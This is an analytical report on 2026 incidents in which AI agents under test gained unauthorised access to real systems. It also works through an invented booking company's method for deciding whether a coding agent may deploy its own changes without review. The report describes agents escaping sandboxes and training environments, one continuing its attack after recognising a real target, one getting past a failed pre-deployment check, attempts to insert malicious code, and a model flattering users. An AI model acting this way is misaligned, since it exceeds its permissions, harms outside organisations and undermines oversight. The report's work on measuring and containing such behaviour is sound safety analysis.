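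Other organisations then searched their own records. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

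Anthropic's incidents had a similar outcome to OpenAI's but different failure modes. Anthropic argues that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, since the models mostly believed that their targets were part of the exercise. In all four runs with its oldest model, however, Claude eventually recognised that the target was real and this didn't lead it to stop, whereas the newest model did stop. Anthropic rightly cautions against inferring a trend from three incidents.

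The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident through a security alert on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, including trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had expected some risk from internet access, but nothing of this "extent and severity".

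*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) concludes that developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports, however, that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of its website. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

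### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said the total could grow.

The count of episodes mixes very different events. Some came from tests in which companies were trying to make models misbehave. The count includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the episodes so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Companies also conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a high count can correspond to a low rate. For example, 20,000 episodes in 400,000 runs (invented figures) would be a rate of 5%. In one published test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but those runs used tasks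 that it couldn't solve without escaping.

Comparing the total with the public databases does not give a reporting rate, because they count different things. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have nothing to do with agents escaping their limits, and most of the companies' episodes would not qualify as incidents because they harmed nobody. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the database's 1,600 entries equal about 5% of the total, but the similarity to reporting rates in medicine is a coincidence.

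The two totals also count different units. Different sources count AISI's case as one incident, 10 runs or 19 unauthorised actions. The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one intrusion, about 700 participating agents or roughly 17,600 actions, the last figure coming from Hugging Face's reconstruction as cited by IST. A company that counts runs can reach a total in the tens of thousands from far fewer separate failures.

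Anthropic's review is better evidence of under-reporting because it started from one defined outcome. It found three affected organisations, and none of the intrusions was public. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Three cases are too few to estimate precisely how often such intrusions become public. Even if each had a 63% chance of becoming public, all three would stay hidden about 5% of the time. But the cases do show that a company can miss intrusions by its own agents for months, and that the victims may miss them too.

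Whether an incident gets recorded also depends on the victim. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had connected the attack to OpenAI's own models. IST points out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, so other victims may be less likely to notice an attack. Public trackers could not record the incidents until someone disclosed them. For instance, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers intrusions between April and July in an entry dated 1 September.

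### Hindsight and false alarms

Someone who knows what happened in July can easily find sentences in METR's report that seem to predict it. But the report would have looked just as prescient if an agent had secretly copied itself or sabotaged a rival's research. Because its warnings fit many possible disasters, the report deserves less credit for fitting the one that happened.

Warnings that came to nothing count too. Most of CLTR's 698 incidents caused no significant harm, and none is known to have led to a major intrusion. METR designed its assessment to be repeated periodically, so a similar warning might well have appeared in a quiet year. Suppose such a report would appear before 90% of half-years with a severe incident and 60% of those without one, and that severe incidents occur in 10% of half-years (invented figures). After reading the report, the chance of a severe incident in the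 next half-year would be

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

That is only slightly higher than 10%. The report could still help a company decide what to monitor, but it would be little help in predicting when an incident would happen. These figures are invented, and nobody has compiled the warnings that no incident followed, which would be needed to replace them with real ones.

A more basic objection is that these events don't test the step from supervised to unsupervised use. They happened largely in testing, where agents had instructions to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Mills's sources said some of the wider set of episodes happened in the real world, but not how many.

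OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated the security test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If an agent did so in 1 of 100 test runs (an invented figure), it might do so in 1 of 10,000 runs under ChatGPT's conditions. A company would then need about 30,000 of those runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A clean record from ordinary use would therefore have been weak evidence of how the model would behave in these tests, and the test results can't be used as a failure rate for ordinary use.

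### Whether it was a one-off

Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, according to Mills. They expect later incidents to be less severe because controls have improved and the test, which involved an unreleased model, was unusual. The hundredfold difference supports this view, as does the fact that after two months of further searching, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still called the attack the most severe incident the company had seen. Security researchers also told Mills that simple fixes would prevent parts of what happened.

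The view that the attack was exceptional is much less convincing when applied to the kind of failure. Agents from Anthropic and Google also reached systems they had no permission to enter, and AISI saw separate agents cooperating in its own test. In all the cases IST reviewed, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. Any organisation can recreate those conditions, so the attack's cause may not be exceptional even if its scale proves to be.

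Parekh reports that an OpenAI agent again got out of its restricted environment during training on 20 September. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, a great improvement on July, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training. In August, OpenAI had said that it expected responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert was that severe. On 26 September, the company said it was pausing training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

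## Judging a proposed increase in autonomy, step by step

Official guidance on giving agents more autonomy mostly recommends going slowly. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance in May with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends that organisations start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), recommends limiting agents' access to tools and data and requiring human approval at significant checkpoints.

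Agreed ways to measure whether an agent is ready are harder to find. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI systems in use, and that practitioners were often unsure what to measure. Still, a company can build a reasonable procedure from existing methods.

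In this example, the company and all its figures are invented. The company runs an online booking service. A coding agent writes changes to the software, and an engineer reviews each one before it is deployed to the live service. The company has records of 50,000 supervised tasks and wants to let the agent deploy its own changes. A regulator could follow the same steps, but would ask the company for the records and check how it had produced them.

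### List the failures and the new conditions

The company starts by asking its engineers what could go wrong, then searches public databases for failures they hadn't thought of. For example, the PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database, so the company checks whether its own agent can reach the backups. Developers' own accounts are useful too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent misbehaviour, including an agent that got past a failed pre-deployment check.

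The company doesn't use the databases to estimate failure rates, and it keeps a failure on its list even if nobody has reported it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that nobody collects the subtler failures that organisations find internally.

For each failure mode, the company writes down what stops it now and what would stop it afterwards:

| Failure mode | Now | If the agent deploys alone |
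|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or overwrites live data | The reviewer | Nothing, unless the agent lacks permission |
| The agent gets past a failed pre-deployment check | The reviewer | Nothing, unless the check is outside the agent's control |
| The agent deploys a silent defect | Automatic tests, occasionally the reviewer | Automatic tests |
| The reviewer and the agent each rely on the other to run a test | Nothing reliable | This can't happen |
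| Two agents deploy conflicting changes at once | Reviewers deploy one change at a time | Nothing yet |

The list will be incomplete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions for a system designed to be flexible. The company therefore keeps a category for unexpected failures and has someone read everything in it.

Conditions will also change, because the agent will deploy at night, deploy more often and work longer without a check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. If this company's agent has also worked mostly in short stretches, its logs are weak evidence of how it will perform in long ones.

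The rest of the example follows the first failure mode. The company defines a destructive action as a command that would delete or overwrite live data it wanted to keep, and fixes that definition before counting anything.

### Count what the reviewers stopped

The company's own logs are the only source that covers both failures and exposure. For every task, the company needs the commands the agent proposed, the model version and settings, whether the agent had access to live data, the reviewer's decision, and how long the reviewer took. Rao and colleagues found that logs are often scattered across different parts of a system, so collecting this data can be a project in itself.

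Reviewers rejected 2,000 proposals in the 50,000 tasks, mostly because of poor code or changed requirements. Two engineers read these rejections and agreed that 40 of them prevented a destructive action. Counting all 2,000 as near misses would have overstated the number of near misses fiftyfold.

### Measure what the reviewers miss

The 40 near misses don't include destructive actions that reviewers approved. To estimate how many of those there were, the company inserts fake proposals containing known errors into the approval queue. They look like the agent's own proposals, and approving one has no effect. Reviewers know that the company runs such tests but not which proposals are fake.

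*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this kind of test, using constructed failures or replays of past near misses. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, lists auditing the effectiveness of human approvals among the measures in Singapore's framework. Asking reviewers how well they are doing can't replace testing them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking agents' work and found that people spotted errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

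The company spreads the fake proposals across different reviewers, times of day, and both busy and quiet periods. Testers in Anthropic's study refused far fewer planted commands late in a session, so testing only fresh reviewers would overstate the catch rate.

The company counts an error as caught only if the reviewer stops it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts detected 44% of planted errors but often left their own ratings unchanged. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the company also has to record how often reviewers reject good changes.

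Reviewers catch 45 of the 60 inserted errors, or 75%. Inserting more errors would make this figure more precise, but it could also make reviewers unusually alert. At 60 in 50,000 tasks, inserted errors are already about as common as real ones.

### Estimate the rate without review

If reviewers catch real destructive actions as often as inserted ones, the agent proposed

40 / 0.75 ≈ 53 destructive actions

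in 50,000 tasks, or about 1.1 per 1,000. At the same rate, there would be about 107 in 100,000 unattended tasks. With 60 inserted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%, which gives a range of 48 to 64 in the original 50,000. The count of 40 is also subject to chance. Allowing for both gives roughly 38 to 75, or 76 to 150 in 100,000 unattended tasks.

The increase in harm doesn't depend on the catch rate. Reviewers stopped 40 destructive actions in 50,000 tasks, so without review about 80 more would go through in every 100,000 tasks. Estimating the total requires the audit, because the total also includes destructive actions that already get past reviewers.

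Inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In that case, the true catch rate is below 75% and the agent is more dangerous than it looks:

| Reviewers' catch rate for real errors | Proposed in 50,000 tasks | Missed by reviewers | Expected in 100,000 unattended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 4 | 89 |
| 75% | 53 | 13 | 107 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 25% | 160 | 120 | 320 |

Making errors that are hard enough to find takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI systems would find 100 errors inserted into psychology papers. The first errors were too basic to tell the systems apart. Better ones required deleting important information as well as adding mistakes. The booking company could similarly insert a change that leaves out a backup step, which is much harder to notice than a command to delete everything.

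Automated checks can also do better on artificial errors than on real ones. Anthropic tested the check that replaces user approval in Claude Code and found that it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These were different kinds of action, so the gap may be only partly due to the artificial examples being easier. If human reviewers' miss rate also tripled, from 25% to 75%, the booking company would be in the bottom row of the table.

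The company can test the 75% figure by searching the live system's history for destructive actions that reviewers approved. If the figure is right, it should find about 13. If it finds 40, reviewers caught only half of the destructive actions. Finding fewer than 13 is less informative, because the search may have missed some.

### Decide what will replace the reviewer

Before the audit, the company decided that an unattended agent must not do more damage than the supervised one does now. At a 75% catch rate, about 27 destructive actions get through in every 100,000 tasks. The proposal would raise that to 107, so the company rejects it in its original form.

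An automated check might make a revised version acceptable. Anthropic's check missed 11% of planted dangerous commands and, in the earlier test on real cases, 17%. At those rates, a check would let through about 12 to 18 of this agent's destructive actions per 100,000 tasks, fewer than the reviewers do. But a check built for another product may perform differently here, so the company should test it on the 40 real actions that reviewers stopped, though these were visible enough for a person to notice.

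Automated checks don't always remove the need for a person, either. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats using the reviewer interrupt the user at least once. If 7% of the booking agent's tasks needed an answer from someone, that would be 7,000 in every 100,000. The company running the agent would have to assign people to answer or let those tasks stop.

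Changing the agent's permissions may help more than either kind of review. The company could require a person to deploy any change that it can't easily reverse and let the agent deploy the rest. This might add little work, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its programming interface appeared irreversible. Anthropic has made automatic checking the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

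### Run a limited trial

The company adopts the automated check and the narrower permissions, then tries the arrangement on 10,000 tasks. During the trial, the agent may deploy only changes that the company can reverse within an hour, and the agent cannot access the backups. Software compares the live data with a backup after each deployment, so a loss is recorded even if nobody notices it.

If the tasks resemble earlier ones, the agent should attempt about 11 destructive actions, and 1 or 2 should get past the check. The company sets its stopping rule in advance. It will pause the trial if 5 get through, or immediately if it can't reverse one of them. This is how likely the limit of 5 is to stop the trial:

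| Destructive actions that get through, on average, per 10,000 tasks | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (the check works as expected) | 2% |
| 2.7 (no better than the reviewers) | 13% |
| 5.3 (twice as many as with the reviewers) | 62% |
| 10.7 (the check does nothing) | 98% |

The trial will almost certainly expose a useless check, but it will miss a doubling of the current risk more than a third of the time. A lower limit would reject more bad arrangements, but also more good ones. A longer trial would distinguish them better, provided the company chooses the length beforehand, because the result means very little if the company keeps extending a disappointing trial until the numbers improve.

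The rule should also specify who can restart the trial and what they must find out first. Otherwise, people who want the project to succeed will decide after each failure whether it counts.

The company should track attempts as well as completed actions. If the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, there will be between 5 and 17 attempts about 95% of the time. Thirty attempts would suggest that the agent behaves worse when nobody reviews its work, even if the check stopped all of them.

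Developers already use versions of both ideas. Anthropic introduced automatic checking in March as a preview on one plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it available to all users in July. It became the default for individual and team plans in August, while large business customers still had to opt in. Each session also has a stopping rule. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and according to Anthropic it ends the session if there is no user to ask.

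### Reviewers who approve without reading

Suppose reviewers stop only 20 destructive actions in the next 50,000 tasks, down from 40. The agent may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped reading. Repeating the audit helps distinguish the two. If reviewers now catch only 22 of 60 inserted errors, the estimated number of destructive actions is 20 / (22/60) ≈ 55, almost the same as before. This would mean that the agent still attempts destructive actions about as often, and that reviewers miss far more of them.

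Review logs should also show other signs that reviewers are overloaded, such as less time spent on each proposal and more approvals per hour. The approval rate alone is ambiguous. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts and later put the figure at 97%, but the rise could come from better proposals or less careful users. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses low-priority ones or adds reviewers.

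### Reports that count against staff

Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Suppose the booking company starts judging teams by how many near misses they report. Reports fall from 30 to 8 in the next 50,000 tasks, but the command log still contains about 40 rejected destructive actions. Managers take the drop as an improvement, when in fact staff are reporting a fifth of these actions instead of three-quarters.

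Comparing reports with automatic logs exposes underreporting, so the company should count incidents from the logs and use reports mainly to understand causes. It should use neither in performance reviews. Where logs don't exist, one sign of underreporting is that reports of minor events disappear while reports of outages, which nobody can hide, continue as before.

Pressure can distort the audit too. If managers rank reviewers by how many inserted errors they catch, reviewers may learn to recognise those errors as fake. The catch rate might then rise from 75% to 95%. If reviewers had become more careful, they would also stop about 51 real destructive actions in 50,000 tasks instead of 40. If that number stays near 40 over several periods, they have probably just become better at recognising inserted errors.

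### A new model halfway through

The 50,000 tasks might cover two versions of the model. Suppose reviewers stopped 32 destructive actions in the first 25,000 tasks and 8 in the 25,000 after an update. The overall estimate of 1.1 per 1,000 tasks would describe neither version, because at a 75% catch rate the old one proposed about 1.7 per 1,000 and the new one about 0.4.

The new version may not be that much safer, because its mistakes may be harder to spot. If reviewers catch only 20% of them, the 8 they stopped imply 40 in total, nearly as many as the 43 estimated for the old version. The company therefore needs a new audit, with inserted errors that resemble the new model's mistakes.

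Even an update that improves a system overall can introduce new failures. After Anthropic strengthened its check against simulated attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate test set, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Developers also can't always predict an update's effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI later suspected that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

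A sudden change in the weekly counts on the date of an update suggests that the update changed the agent's behavior, but the company can make this connection only if the logs record the version. Rao and colleagues list rapid releases from suppliers as a barrier to monitoring. To detect updates that the supplier doesn't announce, the company can have the agent repeat a fixed set of old tasks every week in a test environment.

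### A trial that was too easy

Limiting a trial to reversible changes makes it safer but less representative. Suppose 40% of the agent's ordinary tasks involve live data, and it attempts 2.5 destructive actions per 1,000 of those tasks and 0.1 per 1,000 of the rest. Its overall average is about 1.1 per 1,000. If the restriction cuts the share of live-data tasks to 10%, the average falls to about 0.3, and the trial will look successful even though the agent hasn't improved.

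To detect this, the company compares the trial's tasks with the ones it plans to hand over. Useful measures include how often the agent has access to live data, how many steps it takes and how often it asks for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so a sharp drop in questions could mean easier work. The company can then calculate a separate rate for each kind of task and weight it by how common it expects that kind to be. If the trial left out a kind of task, the company has no rate for it and has to run another trial before handing those tasks over.

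The mix can also change for reasons unrelated to the trial's design. Anthropic noticed that Claude Code's longest turns became shorter after mid-January 2026. It suggested that people might have returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays, and that the user base had doubled, which might have brought in different tasks. A trial that ran only over the holidays could have been a poor guide to how people used Claude Code in February.

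### Monitoring after approval

Evidence is still needed after an increase in autonomy is approved. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models calls for monitoring after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the code nor the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems specify a method of analysis. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when performance moves too far from a baseline, but Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to re-evaluate a system and what should prompt a re-evaluation.

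The booking company can require a new estimate whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change, or when the mix of tasks changes markedly. If the new estimate exceeded the agreed limit, the company would restore human approval until it had found the cause.

The company will have lost its main source of data, since reviewers no longer stop anything. The check's log partly replaces it. At the expected rates, the check would block about 90 destructive actions in 100,000 tasks, enough to reveal a large change fairly quickly. But the log omits whatever the check misses. The company could look for missed actions by having people review a random 2% of tasks in full. These 2,000 tasks would contain only about two destructive proposals, most of which the check would also catch, so the sample would be too small to measure the check's miss rate. Inserting known errors into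 the check's input would measure it much faster, though again artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

Human review of a sample would also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people partly for that reason. The company will need those skills if it ever has to bring back human approval for every deployment.
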